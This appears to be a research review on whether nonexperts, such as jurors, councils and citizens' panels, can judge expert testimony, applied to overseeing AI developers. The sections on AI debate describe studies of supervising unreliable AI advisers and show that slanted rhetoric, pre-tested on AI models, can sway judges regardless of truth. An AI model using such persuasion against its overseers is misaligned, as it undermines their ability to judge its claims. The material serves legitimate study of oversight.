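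A trial in which a good expert faced a poor one gave a more hopeful result. In Fahs-Beck Fund's *Mock jurors’ judgments about opposing scientific experts* (2021), 55 students listened to the trial, half of them with cross-examination of both experts. Cross-examination affected their judgments through their ratings of the poor expert but not the good one, as would be expected if it made them more sensitive to the quality of the testimony. The sample is small, but the set-up is closer to a hearing with two witnesses than most of the other experiments, because students could compare the experts' answers to hostile questions.

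### Fingerprints and firearms

Experiments on forensic evidence seem to show that opposing experts work very well. Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, gave 1,716 adults eligible for jury service a mock robbery trial. In most versions, a prosecution expert testified that the defendant's fingerprints matched those from the crime scene. The defence either called nobody or called one of three experts. The first explained that fingerprint comparison is subjective and can go wrong. The second had examined the print and found it too poor to compare with anyone's. The third had examined it and concluded that it could not be the defendant's. CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2025), a summary of the study, gives the votes:

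| Fingerprint testimony | Voted to convict |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Prosecution expert alone | 76% |
| Prosecution expert, and a defence expert on errors in the method | 58% |
| Prosecution expert, and a defence expert who found the print too poor | 38% |
| Prosecution expert, and a defence expert who ruled the defendant out | 32% |

The prosecution's expert raised the conviction rate by 52 percentage points. The general lecture on errors removed about a third of that increase, and the expert who ruled out the defendant removed about 85%. So a rebuttal about this particular print swayed jurors much more than one about fingerprints in general.

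But the experiment can't show that the jurors detected an error, because Mitchell and Garrett never varied whether the prosecution's expert was right. If the print really was the defendant's, the expert who ruled him out was wrong, and the most persuasive rebuttal misled the most people. To measure detection, they would have needed a second set of trials with the same rebuttals but a stronger fingerprint match, to see whether jurors resisted the rebuttals when they should.

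The jurors who were most worried about acquitting a guilty person were less likely to side with the defence's expert, except when he ruled the defendant out. Similarly, a council member who worries most about holding back a useful product might discount a critic of an AI developer for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich tested the same idea with firearms examiners, who try to match bullets and cartridge cases to a particular gun (*The Impact of Defense Experts on Juror Perceptions of Firearms Examination Testimony*, 2024). Most participants were willing to convict on an examiner's unopposed testimony, and significantly fewer convicted when the defence called an expert. Hans notes that even a witness who only described research on the method's limits reduced the examiner's influence. Participants also came to see firearms examination itself as less reliable,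 so they would probably have trusted the next examiner less, even if his work was good.

Shooter, Scanlon and Cooper (2025), in *Juror Certainty about Firearm Evidence*, found that cross-examination about criticisms of firearms evidence made jurors less certain of it, and that their certainty did not recover when the side that called the examiner questioned him again. The jurors may have been right to remain less certain, because that side responded by pointing out that courts routinely admit such evidence, which doesn't answer the criticisms.

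General doubt still helps if people start out too trusting. CSAFE says that the public typically thinks fingerprint experts are infallible. Similarly, a council that accepts every safety claim might make better decisions after a warning about how often such claims are wrong, though it would still not know which ones were unsound.

### How a contest may change what experts say

In all these mock trials, the researchers wrote the testimony, so the experts said the same things whether or not anyone would challenge them. Real experts may be more careful if they expect a challenge. Cheryl Boudreau and Mathew McCubbins tested this in *Nothing But the Truth?* (2008), in which participants playing experts could choose to lie to participants playing jurors. When two experts competed, they told the truth often enough for the jurors to make better decisions. The improvement was larger if experts faced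 a penalty for lying or a risk that someone would check their statements.

A contest between opposing witnesses might improve the answers an overseer hears, even if it doesn't improve her ability to judge them. A developer's witness may choose his words more carefully if he knows that former employees are testifying at the same hearing, as they did in New York. The effect should depend on whether the critic, or anyone else, could find out that an answer was false, so competition gives a witness little reason to be honest about test results that only his company has seen.

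### What real jurors ask

Nonexperts can also question experts directly. Arizona lets jurors put written questions to witnesses after the lawyers have a chance to object. Shari Seidman Diamond and her colleagues studied 50 civil trials there, in which jurors put 257 questions to experts. Hans reports that only 5.8% of the questions were about credentials or experience. A third were about causation, and others were about the basis for the expert's conclusions.

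Diamond concluded that the jurors were thinking about the content of the testimony rather than relying on shortcuts. This is good evidence that real jurors pay attention, and it makes Cooper's PCB experiment, in which credentials swayed people who could not follow the expert, look less typical of real trials. But lawyers usually go through an expert's credentials when they introduce him, so jurors may have had nothing left to ask about them. Jurors who asked no questions may also have relied more on credentials than those who asked some.

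We can learn much less about accuracy from the jurors' questions, because nobody knows which of the experts in those 50 trials were wrong or whether the questions exposed them. Someone can ask a sensible question about causation and then accept a bad answer.

### Debates between AI advisers

Experiments in AI safety come closer to measuring accuracy. Researchers want to know how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. One proposal is to have two systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges, in the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. To test this, researchers choose questions whose answers they know but the judges don't. They usually compare the debate with a setup in which the judge questions a single adviser, who argues for the wrong answer about half the time. A council questioning a developer's witness with no critic present is in much the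 same position as the judge with a single adviser.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which judges answered hard questions about science fiction stories they could not read. The human debaters, most of them from a university debate team, had read the story and could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges picked the correct answer from two options 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning a single adviser.

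The judges began with almost no idea which answer was right, so even a single adviser seems to have raised their accuracy from about 50% to 74%. The genuine quotations may explain much of that gain. Adding an opponent raised accuracy by another ten percentage points. In about half of the cases where a single adviser misled the judge, the adviser did so by keeping the relevant evidence obscure, which is harder when an opponent has read the same story. In a third of their wrong decisions after debates, judges had stopped too soon, either after one round or right after changing their minds, before either debater could reply to the argument that had persuaded them.

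When GPT-4 replaced the debaters, debate did no better than a single adviser. A year later, Khan and colleagues reported stronger results for AI debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges were 88% accurate after AI debates, compared with 60% when they had neither the text nor a debate.

Results since then have been weaker, partly because the tasks are more realistic. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 68 people, half of whom accepted mainstream science on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical of it. Participants judged factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after a debate and fell from 61% to 60% after a session with a single adviser. Most of debate's advantage came from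 people with mainstream views. Among the sceptics, accuracy was about five points higher after a debate than after a session with the single adviser, a difference that could easily be chance.

In the same study, judges also questioned a single adviser who had no opponent. When the adviser contradicted a judge's first answer, the judge switched 75% of the time if the adviser was right and 51% of the time if the adviser was wrong. So questioning an adviser gave people some ability to tell good advice from bad, but about half of those who were right at first gave up their answer when the adviser contradicted it.

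*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known facts about science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate, but went from 51% to 49% with a single adviser.

| | What the judges could not check | Accuracy with two debaters | Accuracy with one adviser |
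|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Science fiction stories | 84% | 74% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Claims about COVID-19 | 63% before, 70% after | 61% before, 60% after |
| Carro and colleagues | Facts about science and technology | 41% before, 58% after | 51% before, 49% after |

Some of the 16-point rise in the last row may come from judges giving up a wrong answer without recognising the right one. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, and the debate group began below the 50% that guessing would produce. The debate group finished at 58% (about 53 of 92 people) and the comparison group at 49% (about 39 of 80), and chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in four. However, another group's accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after they read the same kind of debate and before they discussed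 it with other people. The two debate groups together were right about 61% of the time, so debate probably helps, but only modestly.

Judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. Carro and colleagues found that judgments made with at least 85% confidence after reading a debate were right 75% of the time, though only about a quarter of judgments were that confident.

### Slanted rhetoric

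In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a debater could win by style alone. For each of four detective stories with a known culprit, one AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both had the whole story and could not invent facts. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, logical fallacies, extra length, or an early claim meant to set the reader's first impression. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a culprit.

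The slanted style moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. The uncertainty range is about 3 to 14 points, and the experiment was too small to show which of the four styles worked. Only 30% of the people who read a slanted debate could identify the slanted side. Those readers chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

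Liu and colleagues had first tested the rewritten debates on six AI models and kept only those that swayed at least one model towards the slanted side and none away from it. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already swayed an AI model, and ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. But a developer could easily test its testimony on AI models in the same way before a hearing.

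Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful debater spoke first and 41% when he spoke second, but speaking order may not explain the difference. The same side spoke first in every version of a story, so the truthful debater spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the two in which he spoke first may have been easier. Overall, the judges were right only about half the time, although both debaters knew all the evidence. The experiment didn't test judges with a single adviser, so it doesn't show that they would have done better without a debate.

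Focusing on physical evidence might help judges. Those who said in their explanations that they had done so were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The first group may just have been more careful, and nobody has tested whether telling judges to look for such evidence would make them more accurate.

### How far an AI hearing resembles a debate

These experiments need questions with known answers so that researchers can score the judges. One debater is therefore always right and the other wrong. At a hearing on AI, both the developer and its critic may be overconfident, and the best answer may be that nobody knows yet, a position no debater in these experiments argued for.

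The debaters were also wrong half the time, so judges had good reason to be suspicious. If most of a developer's answers are adequate, an overseer will get used to believing them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging an AI system they knew was usually but not always right, and concludes that giving them meaningful help is difficult.

The biggest difference is that both debaters always had the same evidence, while an AI developer's critics often have only what the company has published. Suppose the witness from the hospital example tells the council that the model refused every practice break-in. A critic who has never seen the test records can reply only that company tests are often unreliable, which would apply equally to a developer whose tests were excellent. That reply resembles the fingerprint trial's lecture on errors, the weakest of the three rebuttals.

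If the critic has the records, she can say that the model completed twelve break-ins with its safeguards off, and cite the page. Such detail makes her rebuttal more persuasive, but it can still be false. The fingerprint jurors could not tell which expert had read the print correctly, but the council can check the record. Michael's judges could similarly check claims against genuine quotations, and they had the highest accuracy in the table.

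A committee could arrange this by giving the critic the developer's records some weeks before the hearing, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, and asking both sides to name the document that supports each disputed claim. Members should also let the developer reply to the critic before they decide, since the twelve break-ins might have come from an older model. If the dispute is about how a model that doesn't yet exist will behave, there are no records of its behavior to check, and members may leave the hearing trusting both experts less without knowing which was right.

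## Whether group deliberation and citizens' panels improve detection

In most of the experiments on opposing experts, people judged the testimony without discussing it with others. Juries, councils and committees talk before they decide, so a member who sees a flaw can point it out to the others.

Even an uncommon skill is likely to turn up in a large enough group. If a proportion p of people can spot a particular flaw, the chance that a random group of n people includes at least one person who can spot it is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

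| Share of people who can spot the flaw | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 38% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 92% |

When one member of a group spots an inadequate answer, the others still have to believe that person. Shari Seidman Diamond studied the questions Arizona jurors asked experts and watched videos of the jurors' deliberations. According to Hans, Diamond found that jurors who seemed to have mastered the evidence helped the others and tended to have the most influence. This is encouraging, but a confident juror may seem to understand more than she does.

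### What jurors learn from each other

*Science in the Jury Box* (Hans, Kaye and colleagues, 2007) tested jurors' understanding before and after they deliberated. The researchers recruited 480 people reporting for jury duty in Delaware, divided them into 60 juries of eight, and showed them a video of a mock bank robbery trial. The robber had thrown away a sweatshirt with two hairs in the hood, and the mitochondrial DNA in the hairs matched the defendant's. Mitochondrial DNA passes from mother to child, so relatives in the same maternal line share it, and it identifies people much less precisely than DNA from the cell's nucleus.

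Jurors answered 5.6 out of eight factual questions correctly before deliberating and 5.8 afterwards, a gain of about an eighth of a standard deviation. Every jury deliberated, so there was no comparison group, and some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions twice. Hans reports that jurors with less formal education gained the most from deliberation, though they also had the most room to improve.

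Deliberation mostly helped jurors remember facts. For example, the share who knew roughly how much of the DNA the laboratory compares rose from 58% to 69%. But both before and after deliberation, only 51% rejected the claim that the match was completely irrelevant because many other people could have left the hairs. Those who accepted the claim made the defence lawyer's mistake of treating weak evidence as worthless.

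The researchers also planted a false lead. The defendant mentioned a half-brother who lived nearby and had the same father but a different mother. Neither the lawyers nor the experts discussed him, but all except three of the juries did, and most of them saw that he was outside the maternal line. Afterwards, 90% of jurors knew that the hairs could not be his.

Jurors had more trouble with a bad argument from the prosecutor. DNA can vary slightly among one person's mitochondria, so the FBI does not rule out a suspect whose DNA differs from a hair's at a single point. An estimate of how many people might match should include these near matches, but the FBI's expert had counted only exact ones. The prosecutor argued that this didn't matter because the defendant showed no such variation. The defence's expert explained why the defendant's lack of variation was irrelevant.

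About two-thirds of jurors answered this correctly after deliberating. During the discussions, however, several jurors repeated the prosecutor's incorrect argument, even though an opposing expert had already given them the correct answer. Others agreed with them, and one thought that the argument "washes away a lot of the defense case".

Written aids may make discussion more useful. *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence* (2006) reports an experiment in which some jurors received a notebook with the experts' slides, a glossary and a checklist of questions about the DNA. After deliberating, these jurors understood more than those who could only take notes.

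### Whether groups discuss the evidence or the expert

The Delaware experiment mainly tested comprehension. *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) tested whether discussion helps people tell a sound study from a flawed one. The researchers divided 192 students into 32 juries of six and played them a trial about whether PCBs had caused a worker's cancer. One expert described a published rat study with a control group and realistic doses, and the other described an unpublished study with neither. The researchers varied which side had the better study.

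All the juries heard lawyers attack both experts over their credentials, fees and how often they testified for the same side. Half also heard a cross-examination that exposed the flaws in the weaker study. Jurors rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6.

| | Sound study, before and after discussion | Flawed study, before and after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-examination exposed the flaws | 4.52, then 5.07 | 4.45, then 3.52 |
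| Cross-examination did not expose them | 4.64, then 4.76 | 4.88, then 4.36 |

Before the discussion, even jurors who had heard about the flaws rated the two experts almost equally. After it, they rated the expert with the sound study about 1.5 points higher than the other. They trusted the good expert more and the bad one less, which means they had become more sensitive to the difference between the two rather than more sceptical in general. Juries that had not heard about the flaws moved in the same direction, but less than half as far. Cross-examination may therefore be more useful than it looks in experiments where jurors never talk to each other.

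The verdicts were less impressive, as only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the one that the sound study supported. The others chose the opposite verdict or failed to agree within half an hour. This is hard to reconcile with the jurors' individual answers, which on average leaned clearly towards the right verdict after discussion.

The juries did concentrate on the science. Of their 1,642 comments about the experts, 80% were about the content of the testimony and 14% were about surface cues such as credentials and pay. Juries that made a larger share of comments about surface cues were more likely to reach the right verdict, though the statistical evidence is weak. Salerno and colleagues suggest that jurors who favoured the sound study used these cues to persuade other jurors who had not followed the science. The two experts had similar credentials and fees, so the cues didn't favour the wrong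 side. They might at an AI hearing if the developer's witness is much more eminent than the critic.

### Facts that only one member knows

A group can also fail because nobody mentions the fact that matters. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose a student president from three candidates. The best candidate had eight good points and the others had four each. When every member had read everything, 83% of the groups chose him. In other groups, each member saw all of his bad points but only two of his good ones, though the members together had seen all eight. Only 18% of these groups chose him.

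Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Part of the explanation is probability. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows. A fact only one of the four knows then has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact all four know has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴). People also tend to bring up facts that support the choice they already prefer.

One of the better-established findings about groups is that they make worse decisions when the relevant information is divided among their members, a situation called a hidden profile. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024) cites an analysis of 65 studies in which groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the same information. Some groups can overcome this problem. In the paper's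 own experiment, 23 of 44 groups chose the right candidate for a university job.

In their experiment for *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) found that the quality of a group's decision depended only on how much the group discussed facts known to only one member. But mentioning those facts may not be enough. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people part of the information about some job candidates, then a record of a discussion containing all of it. Hardly anyone found the best candidate, apparently because people interpreted the new facts to fit the preference they had already formed.

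A committee could create a hidden profile by dividing a long system card among its members. If one member reads how testers attacked a developer's old safeguards and another reads how they attacked the new ones, neither will notice that the second round of testing was weaker. Members might be more likely to connect the two facts if they shared written lists of their findings before anyone gave an opinion.

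Groups may also do better if their members know each other. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups identify the culprit in a crime. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, while groups that included people who knew each other did best when each member had clues of their own. Council members who have worked together for years may therefore have an advantage over jurors or members of a citizens' panel, who are usually strangers.

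### How a citizens' panel works

Jurors hear the evidence that lawyers choose to present. Members of a deliberative panel can have more control over what they hear, particularly in the consensus conference, a format that the Danish Board of Technology began using in 1987. The Board was Denmark's technology assessment office. A typical conference works like this:

1. The Board writes to a random sample of adults and invites them to apply. From the replies, it picks about 15 people of different ages, occupations and levels of education, none of whom is a specialist in the topic.
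2. The panel reads introductory material and meets for two weekends with a facilitator.
3. During those weekends, the members decide what they want to know and write the questions.
4. They choose experts to answer the questions, usually from a list that the organisers have drawn up, and can ask for other kinds of expert.
5. At a public conference lasting three or four days, the experts answer the panel's questions and the members follow up.
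6. The panel writes a report, trying to reach agreement, and reads it aloud. The experts may correct factual mistakes but may not change the conclusions. The Board then sends the report to members of parliament.

People who have spent two weekends deciding what to ask may find it easier to notice when an expert answers a different question. They can also choose to hear from both a critic and a company scientist. However, a consensus conference mainly produces recommendations, such as whether to allow a technology and under what conditions. These can't be checked against known correct answers, so the reports don't show how often a panel believed a bad answer or rejected a good one.

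Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, which began in 2010, deals more directly with factual claims. The organisers choose about 20 voters at random to reflect the state's population, and this panel spends several days on a proposed law that is about to go to a public vote. Campaigners on both sides and other witnesses make their case and answer questions. The panel then writes a short statement, which the state prints in its official voters' pamphlet.

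In 2010, one 24-member panel considered a measure to impose 25-year minimum sentences for certain repeated sex crimes. The panel warned in its statement that offenders aged 15 to 17 would face these sentences too. Supporters of a measure might well leave out such a fact, but opponents also spoke to the panel, so the members may not have discovered it themselves. The panel opposed the measure 21 to 3, but the state's voters passed it.

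John Gastil, Katherine Knobloch and other researchers who have studied the reviews found few factual errors in the panels' statements. In their survey experiments, voters who read a panel's statement knew more about the measure than voters who did not.

These studies suggest that ordinary citizens can produce a reliable summary of a disputed subject in a few days, but they don't measure detection. A panel can write an accurate statement by leaving out every claim it is unsure about, including true ones. To estimate a panel's d′, researchers would have to check each claim campaigners made to it, then count how many false claims and how many true claims the panel rejected.

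### What lay people know that experts don't

Members of the public may also notice mistakes that specialists miss. A risk forecast depends on assumptions about the world outside the laboratory, and people who work in that world may know that an assumption is false. Waldman draws on the standard example, the sociologist Brian Wynne's study of Cumbrian sheep farmers.

Four days after the rain that followed Chernobyl, a minister told Parliament that the fallout posed no risk to health in the United Kingdom. The government banned moving sheep for three weeks, assuming caesium levels would fall in that time. When they did not fall as expected, government scientists advised farmers to hold on to their animals a little longer.

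When the scientists fenced in some sheep for tests, the farmers warned that this would ruin the results because the sheep were used to roaming the open hills. The scientists ignored the warning. Experts also recommended moving sheep down the mountainsides to less contaminated ground, which was not feasible.

A person could make these objections without knowing anything about caesium. They were also specific, since the complaint about fences would not have applied to a test on free-roaming sheep. Many farmers also distrusted the government more generally, because they thought it had covered up contamination from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear site. That distrust would have led them to doubt a correct forecast as much as a wrong one.

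The mistake behind the three-week forecast was harder to catch. The farmers knew about the peat but probably didn't know that the scientists were relying on tests in clay. This was a hidden profile, since each group had only part of the information needed to spot the mistake, and the two groups barely talked.

Waldman describes a similar failure in 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test hit a Japanese fishing boat outside the official danger zone. The boat had left port before the United States announced the test. A fisherman could have told the planners that crews already at sea might miss the announcement, but not that the explosion would be twice as powerful as they predicted.

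Lay knowledge of AI risks probably has similar limits. Suppose a developer says its model could not do much damage to a hospital because it failed to break into a test network where every computer had the latest software. A nurse might know that her ward depends on a machine nobody has updated for ten years, but she would have no way of knowing that the developer had left some tests out of its report.

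### Citizens' panels on AI

Panels on AI have mostly considered what people want from the technology. In 2019, two British citizens' juries of 18 people each spent five days weighing an AI system's accuracy against its ability to explain its decisions. In medicine, they valued accuracy more than explanations, but they gave explanations at least as much weight in recruitment and criminal justice. The organisers told the jurors how accurate each imaginary system was, so they had no reason to question the figures.

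Connected by Data, a campaign group, organised the People's Panel on AI in November 2023, during the British government's AI Safety Summit. The panel consisted of eleven members of the public, who attended talks by people from companies, universities and charities and then made policy recommendations. In early 2024, 60 Belgians chosen by lot met over three weekends to advise on European AI policy.

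The largest exercise of this kind was a 2023 forum of about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, which the AI developer Meta commissioned and ran with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants read briefing materials, talked in small groups and asked experts questions. They discussed how chatbots should behave, including how human-like they should be.

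In all four cases, the organisers largely decided which speakers and materials participants would encounter. None of the organisers asked participants to judge whether a developer's evidence supported its safety claims. These cases are therefore evidence about public preferences, which legislators need to know, but not about whether a panel would recognise an inadequate answer.

### Who writes the briefing

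Critics of citizens' panels object that organisers can steer the result through the briefing materials. The hidden-profile experiments make this more plausible. Every member reads the briefing, so its contents are more likely to come up in discussion than something only one member knows. If the briefing leaves out a danger, members may never think to ask about it.

The risk is greater when a developer pays for the panel, because it could choose a convenient question and would not have to slant the materials. For example, people deciding how human-like a chatbot should be won't find out whether the company tested it properly for dangerous abilities.

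Defenders of panels reply that good procedure limits this influence. The organisers can publish the briefing and have it reviewed by people who disagree about the subject. They can also let the panel write its own questions and choose its own experts, as in Denmark. A developer could also pay an independent body to set the question and appoint the organisers. Panel members bring outside knowledge too. In the Delaware experiment, jurors compared mitochondrial DNA with what they already knew about ordinary DNA, and a few raised the possibility of contamination, which the defence had not argued.

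These safeguards should work fairly well against a slant that an informed critic can recognise, but they are much weaker when the developer withholds a fact that only it knows. If the company that tested its model on copies of a hospital network never disclosed the twelve successful break-ins, its critics could not add them to the briefing.

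## Whether nonexperts notice evasions and omissions

A council member can't discover a fact that a developer has withheld, but she may notice that its answer leaves part of her question unanswered. She only has to compare the answer with her question, which doesn't require knowing how to test a model, so nonexperts may do best at this task.

### Answers to a different question

*The Artful Dodger* (Rogers and Norton, 2011) reports four experiments on whether listeners notice when a speaker answers the wrong question. In the first, 333 people watched a four-minute clip of a mock political debate. The moderator asked one speaker about either universal health care or illegal drug use, and the speaker gave the same answer about health care in both cases. Participants then picked the moderator's question from four options. They picked correctly 85% of the time when the question was about health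 care, but only 45% of the time when it was about drugs. In the drug case, 40% thought the moderator had asked about health care.

The two topics were easy to tell apart, as 94% of the 48 other people who read the answer matched it to health care. Rogers and Norton think listeners miss dodges because they are busy deciding whether they like and trust the speaker. Among people who heard the dodge, 39% of those without special instructions remembered the question about drugs, compared with 69% of those whom the researchers had told to watch for whether the speakers answered. Interest in politics made no visible difference, as people who had voted in the 2008 presidential election missed the dodge about as often as people who hadn't.

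Listeners were better at noticing a dodge that strayed further from the question. In the second experiment, after hearing an answer about health care, 70% remembered the question if it had been about the War on Terror, compared with 54% if it had been about drugs. They rated the speaker lower for the more obvious dodge, but about as highly for the subtler one as for a real answer. In the third experiment, a speaker who answered the right question but stumbled over his words got a lower rating than one who fluently answered the wrong question. An engineer who gives a council a hesitant but honest answer may therefore make a worse impression than a spokesman who changes the subject.

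The fourth experiment tested a remedy. Half of the 288 participants saw the text of the question on the screen while the speaker answered.

| | Remembered the question without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker answered the question | 85% | 95% |
| Speaker dodged the question | 39% | 88% |

With the text, people did better on both kinds of answer, so it made them more accurate rather than more suspicious. If we count remembering the question about drugs as catching the dodge, and misremembering the one about health care as a false alarm, their sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.8 to 2.8. This estimate is rough, because the experiment measured memory and didn't ask anyone to accuse the speaker of dodging. But the improvement is large, whereas cross-examination and opposing experts often failed to make mock jurors more sensitive to flaws.

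A committee could easily display each question on a screen while the witness answers. It should show the question's full wording, because Rogers and Norton suspect that vague captions like "the economy" help speakers dodge questions. Almost any reply from an AI developer would fit the caption "model testing", but far fewer would fit "Did you test the model with its safeguards off?"

Dodges about AI may still be harder to spot than those in the experiment, where anyone could tell that health care and illegal drugs are different topics. A council member who asks about tests without safeguards and hears about tests "before release" will notice the mismatch only if she knows that these may not be the same tests. However, the participants were only watching, and someone who asked the question herself might remember it better.

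### Watching the witness

People without special training or equipment are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 reports in which 24,483 people tried to do so. On average, they were right 54% of the time, when guessing would usually have made them right 50% of the time. They recognised 47% of the lies but also doubted 39% of the true statements, and the average d′ was only 0.24. Some overseers nevertheless hope to catch a misleading witness by his manner, and according to the paper, American courts encourage this by telling jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand".

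Seeing the speaker helped people detect lies very little. They were right about 50.5% of the time when they watched without sound, 53% when they only listened, and 54% when they did both. Those who read a transcript did not do significantly worse than those who heard the speaker. So a council member who reads the transcript of a hearing can probably spot lies almost as well as if she had attended, and she can check each answer against the question.

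A witness's manner can also make him seem dishonest when he is telling the truth. Across the studies, speakers with a strong incentive to be believed looked less honest whether or not they were lying. Viewers of silent video judged 47% of these speakers' statements truthful, compared with 54% of other speakers' statements. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a later analysis, found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent, so a hesitant engineer would also look less honest.

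Developers' witnesses usually have time to prepare, and Bond and DePaulo found that prepared lies were slightly harder to detect than spontaneous ones. A witness may also unknowingly repeat something false that a colleague told him, which leaves overseers no lie to detect.

### When companies refuse to answer

Refusals are easier to find in a transcript. Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2019), in *Non-answers during conference calls*, studied calls in which managers of American companies take questions from financial analysts. They hired workers through a crowdsourcing website to mark any non-answers in 1,796 replies and copy out the shortest phrase that justified each label. Two workers read each reply, and research assistants settled any disagreements.

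The workers sorted non-answers into three categories: refusals, such as "we do not disclose those numbers"; claims that the speaker could not answer, such as "I don't know"; and offers to discuss the matter after the call. Gow and colleagues used the results to write a program that searches for similar phrases, and ran it on about two million replies from 2002 to 2015. The program classed about 11% of the replies as non-answers, or between three and four in a typical call, and most of these were refusals.

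The researchers tested the program on 500 replies, and their published rates imply that 71 of these were non-answers. The program found 56 of the 71, but it also wrongly flagged 39 of the other 429 replies. Because non-answers were rare, these mistakes made up about four in ten of its flags. The program could mistake "I don't know if you want to provide any additional color", which one manager might say to another, for an admission of ignorance, but a person reading the transcript would easily avoid that mistake.

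Managers were about 6.5 percentage points more likely to give a non-answer to questions about products, and this gap was wider in companies facing more competition. Companies about to raise money by selling shares or debt answered more questions overall. But they were especially reluctant to answer questions about future performance, perhaps because they feared investors would sue if a forecast proved wrong.

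These patterns suggest that companies often refuse for commercial or legal reasons rather than to hide bad news. An overseer could learn more from a refusal by asking several AI developers the same question. If three say whether they tested their models without safeguards, a fourth that calls this information a trade secret has a weaker excuse.

The program was not designed to catch responses that answer a different question from the one asked. Gow and colleagues give the example of Adobe's chief executive, who was asked about high software prices in Australia and talked about another of the company's products. The 11% therefore excludes this kind of evasion, which Rogers and Norton's listeners often missed.

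### What a safety framework commits a company to

Readers of a written policy have time to look for what is missing, and sometimes they can find it just by comparing the policy with the previous version. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) pointed out that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. Anyone who compared the old and new lists of risks could have noticed this, though judging whether the change was reasonable is harder.

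It takes closer reading to find out what a policy obliges a company to do. In its announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised "stronger requirements" for reducing risks. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined what the framework itself requires. They put passages from it next to a description of what each one allows, encourages, requests or demands. Three of the main points are these:

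| What the framework provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| A Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, appoints the group and can reject its advice |
| The group reviews the results of tests for dangerous abilities | The company's leaders can make decisions without the group |
| A committee of the board "can review decisions" and "may reverse" them | The committee has the power to intervene but no stated duty to do so |

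Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework doesn't guarantee any measures to reduce risk. Part of their argument is that it is "nothing more than a PDF file". But that is true of any company's published policy, however strict, so it doesn't help a reader tell a strong policy from a weak one. They also say that the framework "encourages" OpenAI to release models with a medium level of dangerous ability, though "allows" would be fairer. Their evidence is that the company dropped the "medium" label because the label had played no practical part in its work.

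Their comparison of promises with commitments is more useful than their overall verdict. A nonexpert could do much of this comparison by looking for words like "can" and "may" and working out who makes the final decision, as council members already do when they read contracts and laws. The framework still matters, because OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it published a separate document on new legal requirements in May 2026.

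A specialist can notice other kinds of omission. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, calls the new version clearly better than the old one, partly because it covers the danger from models with unintended goals while OpenAI is using them internally. But the post criticizes the sections on safeguards for not specifying how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. A layperson could confirm this omission if told to look for it, but might not otherwise have known that the framework should include that information.

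### Scoring the frameworks

Specialists can list what a good framework should contain, and other people can then use the list. Stelling and colleagues based their 65 criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it reduces them, and who is responsible. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores.

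Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The researchers assessed the frameworks against an ideal that they didn't expect companies to meet yet, and a company may do more than its framework says. Anthropic has since replaced the policy they scored.

Stelling and colleagues did all the scoring themselves, so they didn't test whether laypeople would give similar scores. But the content of the criteria suggests which ones a layperson could use.

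| What the criterion asks | Result | Could a layperson apply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an executive in charge of risk? | Eight of twelve companies scored 0% | Yes |
| Does the company promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports? | All twelve scored 0% | Yes |
| Does it say how often it will repeat its tests? | Anthropic scored 100%, but seven companies scored 10% or less | Yes |
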